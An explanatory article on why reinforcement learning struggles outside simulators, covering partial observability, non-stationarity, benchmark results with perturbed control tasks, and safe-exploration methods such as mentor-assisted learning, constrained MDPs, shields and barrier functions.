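# Safe exploration, partial observability and other unsolved obstacles to real-world reinforcement learning

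## What does reinforcement learning assume that the real world does not provide?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Without being shown the right answers, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to higher totals. The method has produced agents that outplay people at Atari games and Go, and laboratories also use it to train robots and language models. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) observed that uptake has been much slower in plants, vehicles and clinics than in simulators.

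Four problems account for much of that difference. Exploration can do harm, the agent sees only part of its situation, and the environment changes while the agent is still learning about it. There are also so many possible situations that the agent must estimate the value of nearly all of them without having experienced them.

### The learning loop

A cooling plant is a useful running example because engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane have let a learning agent run two real ones. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes the set-up. The plant chills water, which cools the building's air. Every five minutes the agent receives 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. These readings make up the *state*. The agent then chooses an *action*, here a list of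 12 settings, such as how cold a chiller should make its water. Five minutes later it receives a *reward*, here minus the energy the plant used in that interval. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

The reward for one step is a poor guide on its own, since a choice that saves energy now may cost more of it in the afternoon. Agents therefore aim at the *return*, the total reward of a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

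$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. As a rule of thumb, setting $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ makes the agent look roughly $T$ steps ahead (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In the cooling plant, a factor of 0.99 would make the agent look about 100 steps ahead, or a little over eight hours.

A *value function* gives the expected return under a given policy $\pi$. It comes in two forms. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. An agent that knew $Q$ for the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

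All this rests on the *Markov property*. The next state and reward must depend only on the current state and action, however the system got there:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \dots, s_0, a_0) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A decision problem with this property is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The cooling plant may not be one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they call their 50 readings the "state" even though the system is not necessarily Markovian with respect to them.

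The agent does not start out knowing $Q$, and the classic way to learn it is Q-learning. After each step the agent has a state $s$, the action $a$ it took, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It then corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new evidence (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old estimate. The step size $\eta$ sets how much of that difference to close. Suppose the agent valued a setting at −100, then used 8 units of energy and landed in a state whose best action it values at −90. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new evidence is −97.1, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate moves from −100 to −99.71. Each update makes only a small correction and carries information about later consequences back through the table by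 only one step, so the agent has to pass through the same states many times.

The agent also has to try actions that look bad. If it always took the action with the highest current estimate, it might never discover that another was better. The usual remedy is *epsilon-greedy* exploration: the agent takes the best-looking action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a random one with probability $\epsilon$. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the theorem behind this practice, a 1992 result from Watkins and Dayan: Q-learning converges to the optimal values provided that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. In a cooling plant, meeting this condition literally would require the agent to repeatedly turn off every chiller on the hottest afternoon of the year.

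Engineers would not allow that, so Luo and colleagues' controller departs from the textbook. Its neural networks predict the plant's average power use over a fixed look-ahead period, rather than updating one estimate from another. It explores occasionally, but only among settings it predicts will be acceptable.

### What the standard setting takes for granted

A simulator provides five conditions almost automatically: errors do no harm, the run can be restarted, the agent sees the state, the dynamics stay fixed, and data are plentiful. None of these conditions holds fully in a working plant.

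In simulation, an agent can make errors without doing harm and then start afresh. A simulated robot that falls over is upright again at the start of the next episode, and the fall has used only a fraction of a second of computing. In the real buildings, Luo and colleagues had to specify 59 constraints on the settings, which the agent could never break, and another 24 on the sensor readings, where some small violations were tolerable. Real plants also cannot be reset for a new episode. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) studies the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, which runs continuously. Each real experiment there began with the storage tanks at whatever temperature they happened to have. When errors do harm that nobody can undo, the agent faces the problem of *safe exploration*: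 gathering new experience while keeping harm within a set limit, both during and after learning.

The assumption that the agent can see the full state also fails, though less obviously. The Darmstadt network has a heat store with three temperature sensors, at the bottom, middle and top. Because the water settles into layers, three readings cannot determine how much heat the store contains, and most factories have far fewer instruments than this building. Other quantities, such as wear on a motor or the build-up inside a pipe, have no sensor at all. This problem is called *partial observability*. Its formal model is the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only observations that depend on a hidden state.

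*Non-stationarity* is change in the dynamics or the rewards. In the cooling plants, scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and then a cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them. Engineers rewrote the software that passes the agent's commands to the machines several times during the live experiments. Non-stationarity and partial observability are not always distinct. When a pump slowly loses efficiency, the dynamics seem to change only because the agent cannot observe the wear, which would otherwise be one more variable in a system with fixed dynamics.

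Real systems also produce data slowly. At one sample every five minutes, a cooling plant yields about 300 samples a day and about 10,000 a month, and Luo and colleagues report that a facility manager expects the agent to match the existing controller within a few weeks. Even if each of the 50 readings could take only ten values, there would be $10^{50}$ states, far too many for a table with an entry for each. The agent therefore has to use *function approximation*, a parametric model such as a neural network that extends what it learned in a few states to all the others. The convergence theorem for the table does not hold for such models in general.

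Engineers can sometimes restore the five conditions by building a simulator of the plant, but the Darmstadt case shows that this can take considerable work and that the results may not carry over to the real plant. The simulation used a specialised modelling library, and its builders calibrated it against measurements until its two-day totals were within 6% of the real figure for electricity and 5% for gas. Over 90 simulated days, the learned policy outperformed the factory's rule-based controller, with a total reward of −1345 against −1839. Over three days on the real network, it did worse, with −297 against −95. The policy ran stably, but the supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 kelvin, compared with 1.1 under the old rules. The exact ratio of the real-world rewards means little because the test was short and the two runs began from different temperatures. However, Lademann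 and colleagues also compared operating cost per kilowatt-hour, normalised to allow for such differences, and on this measure the learned policy was clearly better in simulation but slightly worse in the factory.

### The nine challenges and the 2020 test

A heating network fails on several assumptions at once, which makes it hard to say which failure did the damage. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, worked in the opposite direction. They took simulated tasks that existing agents solved well and spoiled them on purpose, one respect at a time and then in many respects together. Their starting point was a list of nine challenges from the 2019 paper:

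1. learning on the live system from limited samples;
2. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards;
3. states and actions with many continuous dimensions;
4. constraints that the agent should never, or only rarely, violate;
5. partial observability and non-stationarity, which the list treats as one;
6. rewards that combine several objectives or specify them badly;
7. decisions fast enough for the system's control rate;
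8. learning offline, from the fixed logs of another controller;
9. policies that the system's operators can understand.

The cooling plants in the study by Luo and colleagues presented most of these problems. The seventh, an obvious concern for fast robots, also applied there because the agent had to search a very large set of possible settings and choose one within a minute.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues formally defined all but the last and built them into the Real-World RL suite, an open-source package that extends the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks in simulated physics. They ran their experiments on four of the Control Suite's tasks. In the first, the agent pushes a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, with one motor and five observed quantities. The other three are walking tasks for a two-legged walker confined to a plane (6 action dimensions), a quadruped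 (12) and a humanoid (21). According to *dm_control* (2020), the technical guide to the Control Suite, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, so the maximum score is 1,000, and anything below 800 is clearly sub-optimal. Nearly all of the original tasks are also made easier for the agent because, by default, it can recover the state from a single observation.

The test used two learners, both among the strongest of the time on these tasks. D4PG (Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains one network, the critic, to estimate the value of actions, and a second, the actor, to choose actions with higher estimated values. DMPO (Distributional Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization) weights sampled actions by their estimated value, then fits its policy to the weighted sample. Each learner trained for 30,000 episodes per task, with five random seeds.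 At the standard episode length, that is 30 million steps, which would take about 285 years on a cooling plant that takes one step every five minutes. The easier tasks need only a small fraction of these episodes, but even 100 episodes would occupy the plant for most of a year.

Introduced one at a time, the problems did different amounts of damage. Delayed observations and delayed actions quickly hurt both learners. Delayed rewards mattered much less, and on most tasks the delay had to reach 100 steps before scores dropped noticeably. Sensors that stuck at their last value or dropped out did serious damage once the faults were frequent or long. A fully trained D4PG policy failed completely in many cases when the physics changed after training, for example when the pole's length was altered.

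Dummy dimensions, which are observations of pure random noise, did the least harm of the perturbations. The learners still reached their best scores on the cart-pole, the walker and the quadruped, though they learned slightly more slowly in some cases. This is weak evidence that they can handle large state spaces, because a network can learn to ignore an input that never predicts anything, whereas the 50 readings from a cooling plant all carry some information and their combinations matter. The experiment also didn't change the number of action dimensions.

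The combined tests had three difficulty levels. In the "easy" one, observations and actions were delayed by three steps and rewards by ten. Observations and actions also carried noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At each step, a sensor had a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping out, in each case for one step. The physics varied between episodes, with the pole between 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal length, and there were ten dummy dimensions. The "hard" level raised the delays to nine steps for observations and actions and 40 for rewards, and the noise to 1.0. Each kind of sensor fault had a 10% chance of occurring at each step and lasted ten steps. The agent also had to hold each action for three steps, and 50 dummy dimensions were added.

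| Learner and setting | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, unspoiled | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| D4PG, easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| D4PG, medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| D4PG, hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |
| DMPO, unspoiled | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| DMPO, easy | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1 |
| DMPO, medium | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1 |
| DMPO, hard | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1 |

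The drop in the easy row is surprising because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had picked settings at which the learners, facing each difficulty alone, still came close to their best scores. Combined, these settings cut D4PG's score by nearly half on the cart-pole and the walker, and by almost nine tenths on the humanoid. The quadruped held up best, probably because a four-legged body is hard to tip over, which would also fit with its tolerating slow decisions better than the others. Scores may have fallen partly because delays break the Markov property. With a three-step delay on actions, what happens next depends on commands already issued but not yet carried out, which the latest observation does not contain.

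One known remedy for delay is to put recent history into the agent's state so that it can learn the delay's effect, as Hester and Stone had done earlier with a robot vehicle that had slow brakes. The 2020 baselines were standard learners with settings tuned on tasks without the added difficulties, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe their baseline as "a naive learner that is not designed to answer these challenges". The scores show how well-regarded general-purpose methods of 2020 performed when the usual assumptions did not hold. Purpose-built methods might do better, and researchers have since tried methods designed for safe learning on tasks from the same suite.

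The combined tests also left out constraints and harm. A humanoid could fall in every one of its 30,000 episodes, and the only penalty would be lower reward. In separate runs, the experimenters counted constraint violations, such as exceeding limits on the cart's position and acceleration, but the learners ignored these limits. When the experimenters added constraint satisfaction to the reward, violations fell, but weighting it too heavily quickly ruined performance on the task itself.

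Offline learning would avoid harm during training altogether, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data without experimenting. The 2020 study tried this too, using data from DMPO policies at about 75% of their final performance. It tested D4PG, trained only on this data, and Critic Regularized Regression, which imitates a recorded action when it judges that action better than the policy's average. On data without the added difficulties, D4PG failed on every task, while Critic Regularized Regression did decently on the walker and the quadruped but failed on the cart-pole and the humanoid. The easy combined setting excluded the humanoid because no DMPO policy was good enough there to produce useful data. In that setting, both learners failed on the cart-pole and the walker. Critic Regularized Regression learned something reasonable on the quadruped, but its performance was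 still sub-optimal.

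## Can an agent learn by trial and error without ever doing irreversible harm?

When mistakes can't be undone as they can in a simulator, an agent that learns only from its own trials cannot guarantee both safety and good performance. This can be proved with an example in which the agent has just two buttons to choose from. Every way around this limit gives the agent some knowledge that it did not get by trial and error.

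### Two buttons

Theorists usually measure learning by *regret*, the reward lost through not having followed the best policy from the start. Over $T$ steps it is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*_t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and $r^*_t$ is the reward at the same step of a separate run under the best policy. If the agent is learning, regret grows more slowly than $T$ and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover good performance. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap by its effect on regret, which must grow in proportion to $T$ once the agent is inside.

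Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps and two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 at every press. The other gives nothing and ends all future reward. In the left-fatal world the left button ends reward, and in the right-fatal world the right button does. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses a button, so the probability $p$ that it presses left first is the same in both. Its expected loss is therefore at least $1000p$ in the left-fatal world and at least $1000(1-p)$ in the right-fatal world. These bounds add up to 1,000, so the expected loss is at least 500 in at least one of the worlds.

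Tossing a coin achieves exactly 500 in both, provided the agent then sticks to a button that has proved safe. More computing power or a cleverer exploration rule would not improve on this, because the only informative experiment may itself do the damage. An agent that refuses to press either button forfeits the full 1,000.

The argument rules out guarantees of safety, but not good bets. An agent with sound reasons to be 99% confident that the right button is the fatal one could press left with an expected loss of only 10, though those reasons would have to come from a source other than the buttons.

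### How the standard theory avoids the problem

Most guarantees for exploration assume *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can reach any state from any other by following some policy. The agent can then recover from any mistake, so an algorithm can explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again.

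Other guarantees assume that something resets the agent after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with slow-growing regret over a broad enough class of such environments enter every trap they encounter, because their random exploration sooner or later picks the wrong action. Q-learning's convergence theorem has a similar problem, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which an agent stuck in a trap cannot do.

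Another option is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that approaches this standard in the long run is *asymptotically optimal*. By this standard, an agent that has pressed the fatal button performs perfectly from then on, because no policy could earn any reward after that.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any course of action it has neglected may lead to something better. If it keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually do so. The paper counts losing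 this ability as incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot secure near-maximal reward forever. It describes what happens in the limit, without specifying when, and it does not apply to an agent that can rule out most environments in advance. Even so, it weakens the hope that a sufficiently general learner would work out for itself which experiments to avoid.

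### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel turned ergodicity from an assumption about the world into a constraint on the agent. A policy for exploring is *δ-safe* if, whenever someone calls the agent back, it can get home with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\exists\, \pi_r : \quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}] \,\right] \ge \delta$$

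Here $\pi_o$ is the outbound policy, $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled at time $T$, and $\pi_r$ is a return policy. $B_{s_0}$ equals 1 if the agent reaches its home state $s_0$ and 0 otherwise. The outer average is over $\beta$, the agent's belief about the dynamics $P$.

Because of the order of the symbols, a single return policy must work under all the dynamics that the agent thinks possible. If the agent is certain that one of two exits leads home but cannot tell which, as in the two-button problem, the definition correctly treats entering as unsafe, even though a way back exists in either case.

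Moldovan and Abbeel showed that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for it would also give an efficient method for every problem in the class NP. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3SAT, as a maze whose passages are open or closed depending on which of the puzzle's variables are true. The agent has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution.

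They therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the average of the possible dynamics and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure about them. The agent first computes the best way home from every state, then searches for the most informative outbound policy that keeps the penalised chance of return above $\delta$. This makes the method overly cautious, and in one small test world it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

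Their main experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in a crater. It explored for 15,000 steps, and they scored it by how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in map entropy |
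|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained explorer quickly got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious setting in the table beat it. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average dynamics, with no penalty for uncertainty, did as badly as the unconstrained one. These figures come from one map, and the rover that did best accepted up to a 30% chance of never coming back. With a requirement of 1.0, the rover had no safe way to explore this terrain.

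The two-button argument did not apply to the rover, because the rover started with satellite measurements of the terrain, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and could gauge a slope from a distance before driving down it. Moldovan and Abbeel say this ability to learn about an action before taking it is critical for safety.

### Safe but stuck

An agent without such foresight might restrict itself to actions it already knows to be safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) works out when this restriction keeps the agent from performing well. In the paper's setting, the learner chooses an action in each round and must, with high probability, satisfy an unknown constraint every time. After each action, it can get a noisy reading of how close that action came to the limit.

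Suppose a learner has a set of actions it knows are safe, but even knowing the constraint perfectly on that set would not let it certify any other action as safe. Suppose also that the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by some amount $c$. Then any learner that is sure to respect the constraint can never leave the set, so it loses at least $c$ in every round and has regret of at least $cT$ after $T$ rounds.

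In one example, a constraint multiplies the action by unknown coefficients, and zero is the only action known to be safe. Playing zero reveals nothing about the coefficients because the product is always zero, so the learner plays zero forever. If every action up to some small size is known to be safe at the start, the learner can estimate the coefficients from small trials. If the losses are also linear, regret then grows only at about the rate of $\sqrt{T}$. Methods that expand a safe set start from a similar set of known safe actions.

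The setting has no states and therefore no traps, so the linear loss is due entirely to caution. The obstacle disappears if the learner only has to keep its violations low on average, because it can then occasionally test doubtful actions. This weaker requirement does not help when a single violation is irreparable.

### Asking someone who knows

Someone who already knows which button is deadly can solve the two-button problem in one step. Kosoy's agent can get this kind of help by *delegating* a step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

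The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, with a probability for each. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to these probabilities and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it delegates to the advisor if any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action. It removes hypotheses whose probability has fallen too low. In the two-button example, the agent would delegate once, see the advisor press the right button, and learn that the left button is fatal.

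With discount factor $\gamma$, the agent looks about $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Kosoy proves that its regret grows no faster than $H^{3/4}$ and that the number of delegations scales as $H^{1/4}$. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by constant factors that rise steeply with the number of hypotheses. The agent can also end up better than its advisor, who only has to act optimally some of the time. But the proof assumes finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses, whereas a working plant never returns to exactly the same state.

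To cope with endlessly new states, an agent has to carry advice over from one situation to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the necessary assumption *local generalisation*. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $s$ at step $t$, and let $\pi^m$ be the policy of a *mentor* whom the agent can ask. Then for any two situations $s$ and $s'$,

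$$\left| \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Using the mentor's advice for $s'$ in situation $s$ changes the risk by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$.

Occasionally asking a mentor for help is not enough by itself to avoid catastrophe. In one constructed case, the situations fall into many small sections, and the agent can't infer the correct action in one section from those in neighbouring sections. If the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, there can be more sections than questions, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries little risk, but over a long run the risks compound until catastrophe is nearly certain, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it. A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class of rules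 simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose that same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor; otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving its predictions.

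The proof limits both the number of wrong predictions and how much risk each one adds. With a one-dimensional state, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T^{1/4}$ mistakes when acting without help over $T$ steps. Each happens close to a familiar situation and adds at most about $T^{-1/2}$ to the risk of catastrophe, so the total extra risk is about $T^{-1/4}$, which tends to zero. Because a catastrophe can eliminate the reward from all $T$ steps, the regret is about $T^{3/4}$.

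With $n$ dimensions, the bounds on regret and on questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over a million steps, again leaving out constants, one dimension gives about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps. With the cooling plant's 50 sensor readings, the figure is about 870,000, or 87%. At one step every five minutes, a million steps take nine and a half years. The share of questions approaches zero as the number of steps grows, but too slowly for any operator of such a plant to see it happen in their lifetime. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions and suggest that recorded data, supplied at the start, could improve them considerably.

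### Doing nothing

An agent with nobody to ask may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026, first released in 2025), Liaw and Plaut give the agent a ready-made policy that works well in familiar conditions. For each new input, the agent either *commits* to following that policy or *abstains*. The reward for abstaining is always 0. The reward for committing is at most 1, but it can be negative without limit. As inputs get further from the most familiar one, where committing is known to have a positive reward, the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

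Some caution is essential because an algorithm that always commits in its first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. This includes standard algorithms that begin by trying every option once.

Caution does not prevent large losses when all of an agent's inputs are unfamiliar. The proof again compares two worlds. In the good world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In the bad world, it gives $1 - L\lVert x \rVert$, where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the input's distance from the familiar input. Suppose every input is at distance $T$. A single commitment in the bad world then loses about $LT$, while never committing in the good world forgoes a reward of 1 in each of $T$ rounds. The loss is proportional to $T$ in both cases.

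Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore abstains on every input beyond a radius of $\ln T$, which is about 14 for a million rounds. It divides the region inside into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from any fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than $T$, though only slightly more slowly in high dimensions.

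The agent does make mistakes while learning. The radius limits them to ones that are tolerable over the whole run, and a long enough run can make up for any given loss. The model thus has no true traps, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, and the agent must know $L$ in advance. The agent also needs a safe way to do nothing. A cooling plant can return control to its old software, but a car in moving traffic has no action that is safe in every situation.

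### Reliable mentors and known similarity

A mentor can give an agent the wrong answer. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board about one such case. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

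The car stopped, asked for advice and followed it, as a help-seeking algorithm would have had it do. One incident does not show how often remote agents are wrong, but it matters which guarantee would still hold after a wrong answer. Kosoy's requires an advisor who never makes a fatal error, so a fatal wrong answer would void it. Plaut and colleagues' bound would still hold, but only because it measures regret against the mentor, which excludes harm that the mentor would also have caused. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

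Mentors can also be too slow to respond, or there can be too few of them. Moldovan and Abbeel put the communication delay to a Mars rover at 16.6 minutes, so a controller on Earth could not respond in time if a wheel began to slip. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows.

Cohen and colleagues require less of the mentor. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a small simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is still relative to the mentor's performance, however, and a mentor that explores recklessly can destroy the agent.

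Known similarity seems to be the weaker assumption. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot should carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a sound measure of distance would have to place the two far apart. The agent needs an infallible way to tell how far a new state is from those it has asked about, though it doesn't have to construct the measure itself. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

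In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested agents that could ask for help in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent should collect a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, agents tend to learn to run to the end instead, and they keep doing so when the coin is elsewhere. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all.

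If the distance were computed from such a state, a level with a displaced coin would seem familiar to the agent, and it would carry on without asking. The game at least shows the coin on the screen. In the Darmstadt heating network, two situations can differ only in something no sensor measures, so the recorded distance between them is zero.

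## How do safe exploration methods work, and what must they know in advance?

Safe exploration methods differ in the prior knowledge they need, which may be a model of the environment, a formula that identifies the dangerous states, a limit on how abruptly danger can change between neighbouring states, or a policy that already works acceptably. Some methods guarantee that the agent never enters a forbidden state, while others guarantee only that the average harm per run stays below a limit.

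### A separate budget for harm

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract it from the reward, but then the designer has to guess the right exchange rate, which proved difficult in the tests by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. A *constrained MDP* keeps the two apart. Besides the reward $r$ it has a cost $c$, for example 1 for each collision, and the agent looks for the best policy among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

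$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

However much reward a policy earns, it cannot buy itself a larger budget.

The usual way to solve such a problem is *Lagrangian* or *primal-dual* training. The agent maximises its return minus a price $\lambda$ times its cost, and after each round the algorithm adjusts the price according to the measured cost $\hat{J}_c$:

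$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\right)$$

Suppose the harm limit is 1.0 per run, the penalty per unit of harm starts at 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. With no penalty, the agent learns a fast route that causes 5 units of harm per run, so the penalty rises to 2. The agent then becomes more careful and causes 3 units, and the penalty rises to 3. At that penalty the agent causes 1.0 unit, and the penalty stops changing. The final policy meets the limit, but the agent had to exceed it twice during training, because only exceeding the limit raises the penalty. Starting with a high penalty only postpones the problem, because the penalty falls for as long as harm stays below the limit and can easily fall too far.

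In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a primal-dual baseline repeatedly crossed the constraint boundary, both in a small synthetic problem and in training a language model on human judgments. It also came closer to the best achievable reward than the paper's proposed method, which adds the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the objective. This term pushes the policy away from the boundary with a strength inversely proportional to the margin, and the algorithm keeps each update too small to cross the boundary. To estimate which way to move, the algorithm runs slightly altered copies of the policy. It keeps these within the constraint too, since they could break it even when the main policy does not.

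This works only if the designer supplies a starting policy that meets every constraint by a margin, along with bounds on how quickly the costs change as the policy changes. It also needs a lot of data. In the leading term of the bound on the number of runs, halving the permitted shortfall from the best policy multiplies that number by 64.

### Shields

A designer can add a *shield*, a component that checks each action before it takes effect, instead of changing how the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically.

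The designer first writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. The rule might require a tank to always hold at least a litre of water, or a valve to stay open for three seconds once it has opened. The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. The model can leave out most detail, but it must be conservative, meaning it allows for everything relevant the real environment could do.

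A program then treats the rule and the model as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It removes every state that breaks the rule, then repeatedly removes any state from which the environment could force the agent into a removed state, until none are left to remove. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in the remaining states. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

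The repeated striking out matters because a rule that covered only the present moment would often act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. If the car covers three squares per turn and each turn of braking cuts its speed by one square per turn, it will roll two squares and then one before it stops. The shield therefore has to make it brake while at least three squares are left.

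With a correct model, a shield prevents the agent from ever breaking the rule, during or after learning, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The shield is computed only from the rule and the coarse model, so the learner can be a large neural network. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, see the need for prior information about the system as the main drawback. Shielding also requires identifying the system's current state, which can be impossible when part of that state is hidden.

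### Barrier functions

Control engineers have a similar tool for continuous motion. A *barrier function* $h(q)$ is positive where the configuration $q$ is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The controller may choose any velocity $v$ that satisfies

$$\nabla h(q)^{\top} v \ge -\alpha\, h(q)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition lets the system approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and at the boundary $h$ cannot fall. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, a property engineers call *forward invariance*.

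A filter can enforce this condition with the smallest possible change to the action. With $a = \nabla h(q)$ and $b = -\alpha h(q)$, it leaves a permitted velocity alone and otherwise replaces it by

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{(b - a^{\top} v)\,a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a robot is half a metre from a post, $h$ is the distance between them, and $\alpha = 1$ per second. The robot can then approach the post at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5 and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. At 10 centimetres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second.

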